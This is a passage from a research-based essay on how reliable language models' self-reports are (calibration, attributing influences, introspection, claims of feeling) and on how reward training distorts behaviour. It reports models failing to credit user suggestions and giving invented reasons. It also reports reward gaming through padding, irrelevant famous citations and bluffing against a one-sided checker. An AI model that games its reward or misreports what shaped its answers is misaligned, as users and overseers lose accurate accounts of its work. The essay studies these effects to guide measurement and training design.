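where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is the Brier score, and lower is better. An answer given at 80 percent adds 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores among the models, 0.103 each. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25 percent each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

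ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards knowing the answers. A model that was right half the time and always stated 50 percent would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.25, which is worse than the random guesser. Their direct comparison of average confidence with accuracy is more informative here. It shows that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, and that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on two of them.

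The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model states. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The confidence stated with each answer separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, though the models made only nine and eight errors. When the researchers asked about the same answers in different words, the stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Between 4 and 9 percent of answers crossed the 80 percent line, so a reader who checks everything below it would check a slightly different set depending on the wording.

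Repeating the question was a weaker test than asking for a confidence figure, because four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight recurred in all three repeats. Errors in the answer key also caused seven right answers to be marked wrong. A right answer given with 95 percent confidence looks like overconfidence when it is marked wrong, so anyone keeping a tally should recheck those answers first.

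Any reader can keep such a tally for one assistant, one subject and one way of asking, but it covers only answers whose truth the reader eventually learns. If the assistant says it is "80 percent sure" that lost trust caused the fall in sales, the reader has to assume that its calibration on easier questions carries over to this one. The tally can also show only how often answers given with that figure are right, not whether anything in the model resembles feeling sure.

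### Accounts of why the model gave an answer

No log records why the assistant chose 29 as its cut-off. But the programmer can give it the task again without Marsh and Oduya's paper, much as Fischer and colleagues removed papers from their research assistant's collection. If it still chooses 29 nearly every time, the explanation "because Marsh and Oduya recommend it" is doubtful. If it usually chooses another cut-off, the paper probably made the difference. Such reruns show what runs like the original depend on, not what happened in the original itself. Removing the paper also doesn't remove what the model learned about it in training.

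Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, used this method to check models' accounts of themselves. They asked factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told the model to end with a line naming what its answer depended on, or "none". Then they asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had followed it but gave that answer at most once without it. They counted it as not influential if the model hadn't followed it, or gave the same answer at least three times without it. They left out the cases in between.

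Nine of eleven leading models credited only 1 to 31 percent of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71 percent, but it also credited 65 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 credited 55 percent of the influential suggestions and 23 percent of the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential suggestions a model credits and the share of other suggestions it correctly leaves out. GPT-5 mini scored (71 + 35)/2, or 53 percent, where chance is 50. GPT-5.5 scored 66 percent, and none of the eleven scored higher.

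By Goldman's calculation, a model that only repeats a user's suggestion adds no evidence for it, and most of these models did not indicate when they were doing this.

### Training a model to name what influenced it

Zhou and colleagues then trained four small open models, each on its own answers with only the last line rewritten to match the result of the reruns. This raised balanced accuracy on user suggestions from 49–80 percent to 85–90 percent.

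The remaining errors went in both directions. Before training, Qwen3-8B, one of the models, credited none of the influential suggestions in the test. After training, it missed 14 percent of them and wrongly credited 14 percent of the suggestions that had no influence. Suppose, for illustration, that a suggestion decides one answer in five. Out of 1,000 answers, the trained model would credit the suggestion in 172 of the 200 cases where it mattered and in 112 of the 800 where it didn't, so 61 percent of its credits would be right. When it wrote "none", it would be right 96 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if it always wrote "none".

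The researchers reviewed 50 errors of each kind. In 48 of the false credits, the model credited information that agreed with its answer but that it hadn't needed. In 32 of the omissions, it presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge. Errors were more common when the model was unsure of the answer, which is when readers most need to know its source. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy was 77 percent on answers that agreed with the suggestion, compared with 86 percent overall.

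The improvement was narrow in other ways. Training on user suggestions alone made Qwen3-8B worse at crediting tool output, with balanced accuracy falling from 72 to 53 percent. Training on four kinds of information helped with some new kinds, but hardly at all with notes in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. Another version learned to acknowledge suggestions in its written reasoning, where it reached 74 percent, but its final answers, which users see, stayed at chance. So accurate attributions for one kind of influence, or in one part of the output, don't guarantee accuracy in another.

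Readers can apply the test without waiting for better training. Someone who has told an assistant their opinion can ask the same question in a new conversation without stating that opinion. Comparing the two answers gives better evidence of whether the opinion influenced the assistant than asking the assistant does.

### Predictions of the model's own behaviour

Anyone with access to a model can, in principle, easily check its predictions about its own behaviour by running it, so those predictions are seldom worth asking for. Researchers have been more interested in whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can, which would suggest that it has information about itself that the outsider lacks.

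In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models for some property of the answer they would give to a prompt, such as its second letter, without letting them write the answer first. They trained one version of Llama 70B to predict itself, and trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o, so general ability doesn't explain why each model predicted itself better than the other model did. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35 percent.

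The researchers also trained GPT-4o to behave differently without telling it about the change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time.

The advantage disappeared on harder predictions. When predicting the tone of a film review they would write, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time about whether hints or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 percent of the time. A user would have more reason to ask about this than about a second letter, and GPT-4o was at least as good a source as Llama itself. These models are old now, but in the forecasts about open conjectures, a much more capable model was also badly wrong about its own performance.

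Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, studied models' choices instead of their reports, using a method from research on animals. A model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. If it had a usable sense of what it knew, it should have kept the questions it could answer and passed on the rest. Ackerman compared these choices with the model's earlier results on the same questions, controlling for how hard each question looked. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.3, although newer models tended to do better. Some models rarely passed questions on even when the teammate's record was perfect. Training can evidently shape a model's choices as well as its reports, so choices aren't a completely reliable measure of what a model knows about itself.

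### Planting a concept and asking about it

Another approach is to change something inside the model and see whether its report changes. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. The changes were to the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes in each of its layers as it processes text. The experiment had three steps:

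1. Ask the model to tell something about a word, such as "bread", and record the activations just before it replies. Subtract the average for other words. What remains represents the concept of bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the recorded pattern to the activations in some trials and nothing in others. A trial is a success if the model reports an injected thought and names the right concept, without first writing the word and reading it back.

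Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in the test, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, neither reported an injection, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the false alarm rate at 3 percent. A report of an injected thought was therefore good evidence in this setting. Because the models usually missed the injected concept, a denial was almost no evidence that nothing had been injected. The result also depended on explaining the set-up to the model. When Lindsey only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers in 2 of 50 trials suggested that it had noticed the injection.

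Lindsey distinguishes accuracy from grounding. A model may correctly describe itself as a neural network because it learned to say so in training, not because it detects anything about itself. The description is grounded only if a different internal state would have produced a different description. Injection tests grounding directly, but only for the parts of the report that the researcher controls. When a model added that an injected thought seemed "overly intense", the experiment could not show whether that was true.

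Another experiment gives a reason to distrust the explanations that come with such reports. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and then asked the model whether the word was intended. The model normally answered that it was an accident. If Lindsey had also planted the matching concept in the earlier activations, the model was more likely to answer that the word was intended, and it gave a reason for having thought of it. The answer did depend on an earlier internal state, but the reason was made up.

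### Introspection or a sense that something is odd

Other researchers have since repeated the injection experiment on open models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reviews several of these attempts. Rivera and Africa trained a Qwen model to detect injections, and it detected 95.5 percent of them with no false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald found that models notice an irregularity but don't reliably identify the concept, and guess common words such as "apple" instead. Macar and colleagues added a single learned pattern to a Gemma model, which increased its reports of injection by about 75 percent and left most of the underlying computation unchanged. How often a model reports an injection therefore depends partly on how readily training has made it say so.

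Singh and colleagues suspected that models detect anything odd, regardless of its source. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B, which had detected injections much as Claude did, also reported an injected thought in this condition. When the researchers let the models report a manipulated prompt as a third option, Llama performed near chance, and Gemma mostly reported no intervention. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models, which might have been able to distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought.

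They also object that detecting a change in activations isn't enough for introspection, because everything a model does uses its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive is reading its own representation of the review, but nobody calls that introspection. In their view, introspection requires a second process that monitors the first, and behaviour alone can't establish that one exists.

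That is a reasonable definition, but a reader deciding what to believe may not need the second process. A report that reliably changed with the state it describes would be good evidence of that state, whatever mechanism produced it. The failure to tell a strange prompt from a changed activation matters more, because it means the report "I detect an injected thought" doesn't reliably track injected thoughts.

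### Looking for the cause inside the model

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) looks for grounding in the network itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 invented characters, such as which washing machine to buy. Each character had weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, but the training examples showed only the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

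After 1,000 steps of training, the model chose well. Its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, where 1 would be perfect, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By 3,000 steps, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The team then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one in each pair reported accurately.

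For every model, the paper estimates how much each trained component contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. If a report comes from the preference it describes, the same components should contribute to both. The similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. The calculation doesn't use the content of the reports, so it could in principle be applied to reports that nobody can verify.

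The test works on groups of models but not yet on single models, because the accurate reporters' scores varied widely. If their scores followed a bell curve, about one in six would fall below the average of the inaccurate reporters. Atkinson and colleagues also needed the hidden weights to confirm that similarity goes with accuracy, and there are no equivalent known values for checking a model's reports of reluctance.

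### Reports of experience

A statement such as "I was reluctant to touch a second file" is hard to check, partly because of how models learn to produce such sentences. A model first learns from text by people, many of whom describe their feelings. In the small open models that Šekrst studied, training on example dialogues then made speaking as an AI the default, and further training on pairs of better and worse answers suppressed most claims to have a mind.

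Šekrst argues that a model's report is evidence about its inner life only if the report is about the model that produces it and depends on the state it describes. When researchers asked one assistant model to write its own diary, it described an ordinary human day, so the "I" in the diary didn't refer to the model. The models' self-descriptions also changed with the framing, and removing the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak changed them more than any rewording of the question.

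The argument applies equally to claims and denials, a problem *The Inconsistency Critique* calls the "credibility trap". The paper points out that a denial of consciousness from a model trained to deny it may be mere compliance. Training can likewise produce expressions of uncertainty or claims of rich experience. If training makes a sentence equally likely whether or not the state is present, the sentence is no evidence either way. Someone who thinks a model is unlikely to be conscious shouldn't become more confident because the model denies it.

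But training can also make self-reports more accurate, so its influence can't be the whole objection. Zhou and colleagues trained their models to write particular sentences about themselves, which made those sentences better evidence. This was possible because they could grade each sentence against the reruns. Developers have no such measurement of experience, so they can reward a sentence about it only for how it sounds or whether it follows a policy.

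One reply is to trace what caused a report, as Šekrst did through published training data and Atkinson and colleagues did inside the network. So far, tracing is better at discrediting reports than at supporting them. If the same sentence appears many times in the example dialogues, that is a good reason to discount it. Evidence that a report depends on some internal pattern shows that the report is grounded in something, but doesn't establish that the pattern is reluctance or that a model can feel it. Outsiders also can't trace the training of most commercial models, because the companies don't publish the data.

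Another reply is to require that reports vary only with the state they describe. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task, in which a program rejected every submission for a new reason. The models had to rate their distress from 1 to 7 with each action. They could also use a tool whose description said it would clear "accumulated state" and restore a neutral baseline. The tool did nothing, but the ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the models used it. A tool with a neutral description had much less effect. In two of the four models, the drop remained when Szeider told them to rate only their progress and ignore the tool's wording.

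The ratings clearly don't track progress on the task, but it is harder to tell whether they track anything else. A person who takes a sugar pill described as a painkiller may truthfully report less pain. Szeider allows for a similar possibility here, that the description changed some internal state, which the ratings then accurately reflected. Testing this would require an independent measurement of that state.

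Šekrst notes that Anthropic already interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences. The interviews take little effort, and the records could become useful if researchers later learn what such answers depend on. Until then, the records show only what a model says when asked those questions.

### The comparison with people

People also give unreliable accounts of themselves. Singh and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who found that people often attribute their behaviour to causes that had nothing to do with it, and Koriat (1997), who showed that people judge their own memory partly by shallow cues such as familiarity. A colleague who says "I chose this because the paper recommends it" may be as wrong as the assistant, because both can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real cause.

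The comparison with people gives less support to a model's statements about feelings. Each of us knows from our own case that pain tends to make us say we are in pain, and other people have similar bodies and nervous systems, so we have reason to connect a stranger's report with a feeling. A model learned its words from people, so it would probably produce similar sentences with or without the feeling.

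*The Inconsistency Critique* objects that people already accept some reports about a model's own states, such as statements of uncertainty, but reject those that would create moral obligations. The suspicion that they do this partly out of convenience is fair. But researchers also have a record of how often statements of uncertainty were right, and they have no such record for reports of feeling. If they built a comparable one for some report of feeling, readers should change their view of that report, even if doing so is inconvenient.

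### How far to rely on them

The evidence doesn't justify dismissing every statement a model makes about its own states. Researchers can test whether to trust a particular kind of statement from a particular model by comparing many such statements with something they can measure. A company could publish the results for each new model, as it might publish the model's error rate on citations. Readers would then be relying on the people who ran the tests, and would need new results whenever the model changed. No such results are available for most of these statements in most current products, and readers can't inspect the model's activations instead.

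The programmer can still use each of the assistant's four sentences. The 80 percent figure can help the programmer decide what to check first, and it may become useful as a probability if the programmer tallies how often such estimates prove right. Running the task a few times with and without the paper would test both the reason the assistant gave and its prediction. The remark about reluctance should not change the programmer's estimate of the model's feelings, but it may point to a real risk in the code. The programmer can ask what would break if the assistant changed the second file, and then test the answer.

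## What models learn when readers reward answers that look checkable

Readers who trust a statement because it has a citation may also affect how later models are trained. Users of many chatbots can rate an answer or choose between two, and companies can use this feedback for training. Since few readers open the citations, their feedback may reward answers for looking checkable.

### How votes become a reward

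People can't judge every answer that a model produces in training, so developers collect votes on pairs of answers and fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score. If *d* is answer A's score minus answer B's, it predicts that the share of voters who prefer A will be

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.7, for example, 62 percent of readers should prefer A. Developers fit the reward model's scores to the readers' votes, then train the main model to write answers that score highly.

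Votes don't record why people preferred an answer, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the voter may not know. The reward model learns whatever features tend to appear in winning answers, including ones that voters wouldn't defend if asked. If answers with more citations win more often, the reward model will probably score citations highly, whether or not anyone opened them.

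### When only one of two qualities counts

The economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991) study this problem in employment. Their paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considers jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, a teacher paid by test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

Suppose a company hires a researcher to write reports. The researcher spends *c* hours finding sources and *s* hours confirming that they support the text, and a report is worth *c* × *s* because neither job is useful without the other. On a fixed salary, the researcher willingly works six hours and splits them evenly, as the company asks, so the report is worth 3 × 3, or 9. If the company instead pays for each citation, the researcher works ten hours and spends them all finding sources, so the report is worth 10 × 0, or 0.

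A smaller payment per citation wouldn't help, because finding sources would still pay more per hour than reading them. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better to pay a fixed salary even when it can measure one part of the job perfectly. The incentive on the measured part should be weaker when the other parts are harder to measure.

Training could in principle improve both qualities at once, but an answer has limited room, and an irrelevant citation is easier to produce than a supporting one. If both kinds of citation earn nearly the same reward, training does little to favour supporting ones.

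### What voters preferred

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from the public on pairs of answers by models with web search. They estimated how much each feature of an answer contributed to winning. For about 800 conversations, they had a model compare each claim with the page cited for it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. On the paper's normalised scale, one extra unit of either would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50 to about 57 percent. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

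If the two scales are comparable, two units of irrelevant citations would score 0.54, while one unit of supporting citations would score 0.29. A reward model that learned these preferences would therefore favour an assistant that cited often and carelessly.

In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, researchers judging answers to scientific questions rewarded supporting citations and penalized faulty ones by about the same amount.

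| Feature of the answer | Miroyan and colleagues, public votes | Zhao and colleagues, researchers' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, counted together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The most obvious difference between SciArena and Search Arena is who voted. SciArena's first 102 voters were researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training before voting. When a second expert judged the same pairs, the two agreed 82 percent of the time. In Search Arena, excluding ties, experts agreed with the original voter on 68 percent of a small sample, though some of that gap may come from questions whose purpose only the person asking knew.

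The answers differed too. Both models in a SciArena contest worked from the same 30 retrieved passages and wrote plain text, which left fewer superficial differences to influence a vote. In Search Arena, each system ran its own searches. Miroyan and colleagues also found that some citations labelled irrelevant came with claims that went only slightly beyond the source, which a voter might reasonably have found useful. Longer answers tend to contain more citations of every kind, so voters' preference for length may account for part of both coefficients. Neither study changed the citations while holding the rest of the answer fixed, so neither can establish that the citations caused an answer to win.

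In Search Arena, answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media also did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for recent events. A reward model trained on these votes wouldn't learn those reasons, though, and might give lower scores to any answer that cites Wikipedia.

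### Variety, number and judges that can't open a source

Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, along with 169 from another collection, ResearchQA. They separated the number of citations from their variety, which they measured by

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of an answer's citations that go to one source, and the sum runs over the sources. Eight citations to a single paper score 0, and eight spread evenly over four papers score 2.

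Experts preferred answers with more varied but fewer citations. In SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. In ResearchQA, the effects were +11.7 and −6.5 points. The negative effects seem to conflict with the small positive coefficient for the number of citations in the table, probably because Hou and colleagues held variety constant, so extra citations mostly meant citing the same papers again.

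Developers often replace human voters with model judges, which are much cheaper. Hou and colleagues gave four model judges the same pairs of answers, without access to the cited sources. On SciArena, variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5 to 8 points with these judges, several times the effect on researchers. On ResearchQA, the effect was significant for two of the judges, at 8 and 9 points, but smaller than the effect on human experts. The experts also marked answers down by 10 points when the numbered citations didn't match the reference list, while the model judges showed no comparable penalty.

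In another experiment, the researchers altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text alone. Wrong years or scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the links so that each title led to a different paper lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, even though clicking one link would have revealed the swap. That drop was significant for just two of the judges.

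Training on a judge's overall impression can make a model less accurate. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen3-8B, a small open model, according to a model judge's rating from 0 to 10 in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9 to 65.4 percent, though its short answers improved slightly. When the researchers corrected the one factual error in a sample answer, the judge raised its rating by 0.1.

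### Real papers on the wrong subject

A developer can avoid the judges' weaknesses by having a program look up each reference. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, trained a small Llama model this way on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions. The model had no web search, so its references came from memory. If every sentence has a citation, the reward is

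(real references − 2 × fabricated references) / all references.

An answer with three real references and one fabricated reference scores (3 − 2)/4, or 0.25. Uncited sentences lower the score by up to 0.1, and an answer with no references scores −1. The reward does not depend on whether the cited papers are relevant to the question.

Training lowered the share of fabricated references from 85.5 to 76.7 percent, and the model gave 71 percent more real references for the same questions. It did this partly by citing what it could most easily recall. Mentions of the New England Journal of Medicine rose from 68 to 89. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the original model cited a study with that subject in its title, while the trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

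Goyal chose that question as an example because its score fell the most, so the habit didn't raise the score there. The model presumably picked up the habit on questions where famous papers were also relevant. Goyal didn't measure relevance across the other questions, so the project shows that the distortion can happen, but not how common it is.

The reward also made the remaining fabrications slower to expose. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54 to 14 percent, and a DOI is the quickest thing for a reader to check. Most of the lost DOIs were probably wrong, because the program rejected references whose DOI led to a different paper.

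The formula also contains a loophole that the model didn't use. An answer scores below −1 if fewer than a third of its references are real, which is worse than citing nothing. The model's average was −1.56 before training and −1.31 after, so it could have scored higher by dropping its references. It continued to give seven or eight references per answer, probably because it rarely wrote an answer without any, and training can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs.

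Votes could encourage a subtler distortion that existence checks and support checks would both miss, because every citation is real and supports the text. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues used people's preferences to train OpenAI's WebGPT to search the web and quote what it found. They warned that a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick sources that people find convincing, even if those sources didn't reflect a fair assessment of the evidence.

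### Padding an answer and leaving things out

Rewarding the share of true claims partly avoids Goyal's problem with relevance, because the reward depends on what the answer states. But a model can raise that share without removing any errors. If an answer contains eight true claims and four false ones, 67 percent of its claims are true. Adding 12 true but obvious claims raises the share to 20 out of 24, or 83 percent.

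Chen and colleagues trained a model using VeriScore, a program that extracts and checks claims, as the reward. The share of false claims in its long answers fell from 61.9 to 40.6 percent. But the model also learned to add correct but irrelevant information, and to write trivially true general statements instead of informative details. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2.

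A model can also raise the share of its claims that are true by leaving claims out. If an answer's other claims are all 95 percent likely to be true, dropping a useful claim that is only 70 percent likely raises the expected share. But a researcher looking for leads might prefer to have that claim, marked as uncertain.

Models can also learn to favour familiar facts over relevant ones. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewarded sentences according to how often their subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. In a sample of 700 sentences, 81 percent were correct among those whose subject and object appeared together at least 20 times, compared with 24 percent among those whose subject and object never did. The count is therefore a useful clue to correctness, but rewarding it penalises rare facts. One of the six models they trained sometimes drifted towards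 familiar background facts and away from the fact the question asked for.

### Vaguer statements

A speaker who says nothing definite can also avoid being caught in a false statement. If a scheme deducts points for false statements and gives none for true ones, a statement too vague to be false always scores at least as well as a specific one.

There is good evidence that people respond this way. In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) worked with the Italian fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica. Each week for ten weeks in 2021, they randomly selected one member of parliament who had made a false statement the week before, and Pagella Politica published a correction that tagged the politician on Twitter. The corrected politicians made fewer false statements than other politicians, by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to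 eight weeks. They also made fewer statements overall, and a larger share of those were unverifiable, but they didn't make more correct statements.

Only ten politicians received a correction, though Mattozzi and colleagues report similar results from a pilot and from observational data. The corrections were also all negative, so a politician could lose by making a false claim but gain nothing from a true one. A reward for correct specifics could have a different effect.

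In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) argue from a theoretical model that easier fact-checking makes public information less precise. In the model, a speaker who wants to influence a large audience commits in advance to a way of reporting. Listeners hear the message, and those who can check it easily enough then find out the truth. Bold claims invite scrutiny, so the speaker's best policy is a vaguer message when checking gets easier. This result requires that the speaker can add an unverifiable label to the evidence. With hard evidence alone, easier checking could make public information more or less precise.

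Their formulas don't fit this explanation well. If a listener thinks after the message that a claim has probability *μ* of being true, checking is worth *μ*(1 − *μ*) to them. That is greatest at one half, so the messages that attract the most checking are the ones that leave listeners most unsure. The speaker's loss, before the requirement of truthful reporting comes in, is

*b*² + (1 − *λ*)² *μ*(1 − *μ*),

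where *b* is the speaker's bias and *λ* the share of listeners who check. It is smallest when listeners are certain, so the speaker would do best to reveal everything, however cheap checking became. The paper only sketches the proofs of its main results, and the sketches don't resolve this. Lukyanov and Safaryan also cite a model by Matysková and Montes (2023) with a single listener, in which a speaker may give more information to make checking unnecessary. The theory is therefore a weak reason to expect vaguer answers from models.

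Direct evidence on whether models become vaguer is mixed. The VeriScore reward encouraged general statements, which are a form of vagueness. But in Goyal's project, phrases such as "may" and "further research" stayed at about four per 1,000 characters throughout training. His reward scored the references rather than the claims, so hedging a claim would not have raised the model's reward.

### A reward that removed mostly false claims

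Chen and colleagues got much better results by giving each answer a single reward of either 1 or 0. A program retrieves passages from web pages on the subject, and a model compares the answer with them. The reward is 0 if anything in the answer contradicts the passages, and 1 otherwise. Padding an answer doesn't raise its reward, because a single error still reduces it to 0.

After training, the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. The model's AlpacaEval score changed little, from 54.7 to 53.9.

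This reward could easily have produced very short answers, because adding a claim can never raise the expected reward. If each claim is independently 95 percent likely to be right, an answer with 10 claims has a 60 percent chance of containing no errors, and one with 20 has a 36 percent chance. "I don't know" gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, so training on this reward alone would never favor answering over abstaining.

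A second term in the training objective prevents this. Training maximises

reward − *β* × distance from the original model,

where the distance measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. In theory, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/*β*) and rescales the results. Every answer that earns 1 gains by the same factor, so a detailed correct answer keeps its original odds against a brief one. Actual training only approximates this. When Chen and colleagues set *β* to a third of the value they recommend, the model wrote overly short answers and its AlpacaEval score fell. A stronger penalty has much the same effect as the weak incentives that Holmström and Milgrom recommend when an important quality goes unmeasured.

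The trained model learned to decline some questions. On one set of short questions about people and things, it answered "I don't know" 55 percent of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22 to 40 percent. It also declined some questions it would have answered correctly. When the researchers required an answer every time, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

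### Which design choices made the difference

The successful reward judged the whole answer and gave no partial credit, and the variations that Chen and colleagues tried help to show why it worked. When they turned VeriScore into a pass or fail at 50 percent, the model remained sensitive to style, so a two-valued reward isn't enough by itself. Rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicted brought back correct but less relevant statements. When the same checking model rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10, training exploited its bias toward certain styles.

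Scoring new answers as the model changed also mattered. Training it on the most accurate of eight answers it had written beforehand lowered the share of false claims in long answers by only one percentage point. The researchers stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10 percent on any test of general abilities, which helps explain why the model kept them.

Fan and colleagues rewarded their model directly for correct final answers, in addition to the Wikipedia counts. On one set of trivia questions, a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 58 to 66 percent with both rewards, but only to about 60 percent without the counts and 59 percent without the reward for correct answers. This method works only where someone already has the answers. For open-ended questions, developers still depend on votes or retrieved evidence.

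Hou and colleagues recommend collecting votes with clearer instructions about citations and tools that show voters the relevant passage, and giving model judges access to the sources. Access alone may not be enough for voters, who often don't open sources even when they can. Showing them the passage beside the claim makes checking easier.

The successful reward, which checks claims against retrieved passages, lets a false claim pass if none of those passages contradicts it. Chen and colleagues also left out training questions for which they found fewer than three usable web pages. Their results therefore apply best to well-documented subjects. The results come from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial ones.

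If the assistant cited Marsh and Oduya's paper for its sentence that rows with two-digit years mostly date from before 1995, the sentence would earn full marks on a test of whether the source exists. It might also pass a test of whether the paper contradicts it, since the undated rows could be old. The narrower sentence about two insurers' files would do no better on either test, and a voter who doesn't open the paper may like it less. Training would favour the narrower sentence only if the scorer opened the paper and gave less credit for a claim that goes beyond it.

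## What models learn when a checker can confirm only some answers

Developers can use a program to check each answer instead of basing the reward on readers' votes, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer matches a known correct one and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker usually runs tests.

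The method has a gap wherever a checker can confirm one answer but not its opposite. Running a program can confirm that it fails on a particular input, but tests can rarely confirm that it is correct. If training rewards a model for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no fault, it also rewards that answer for every faulty program whose faults the tests miss.

### A sure payoff against an uncertain one

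Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. The model reads a program and answers CORRECT or BUGGY. CORRECT earns *b* without a check. BUGGY earns *r* if the model also supplies a certificate, here an input on which the program fails, and the checker confirms it. Otherwise BUGGY earns nothing. Let *p* be the share of the model's certificates on buggy programs that the checker accepts. On a buggy program, CORRECT is a bluff that always earns *b*, while an honest attempt to prove the bug earns *pr* on average.

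The training method takes a group of answers to the same question, strengthens those that score above the group's average and weakens those that score below it. Suppose that *k* of the *n* answers are bluffs and the rest are attempts. The average reward is then expected to be

(*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*) / *n*.

Subtracting this from *b* shows that a bluff scores above the average by

((*n* − *k*)/*n*) × (*b* − *pr*),

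and the same subtraction for an attempt gives (*k*/*n*) × (*pr* − *b*). So in any group that contains both, training favours the attempts if *pr* is larger than *b*, and the bluffs if it is smaller. Honesty should survive when *pr*/*b* exceeds 1.

One of the models, a small one built for programming, had a *p* of 0.735, so its attempts earn more than bluffs on average only if *r* exceeds *b*/0.735, or about 1.36*b*. The experiments set *b* at 0.3, which puts the threshold for *r* at about 0.41. With *r* at 0.51, an attempt earns 0.375 on average. In a group with four bluffs and four attempts, the average is 0.3375, so each attempt is expected to score 0.0375 above it and each bluff 0.0375 below.

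### The pull of the correct programs

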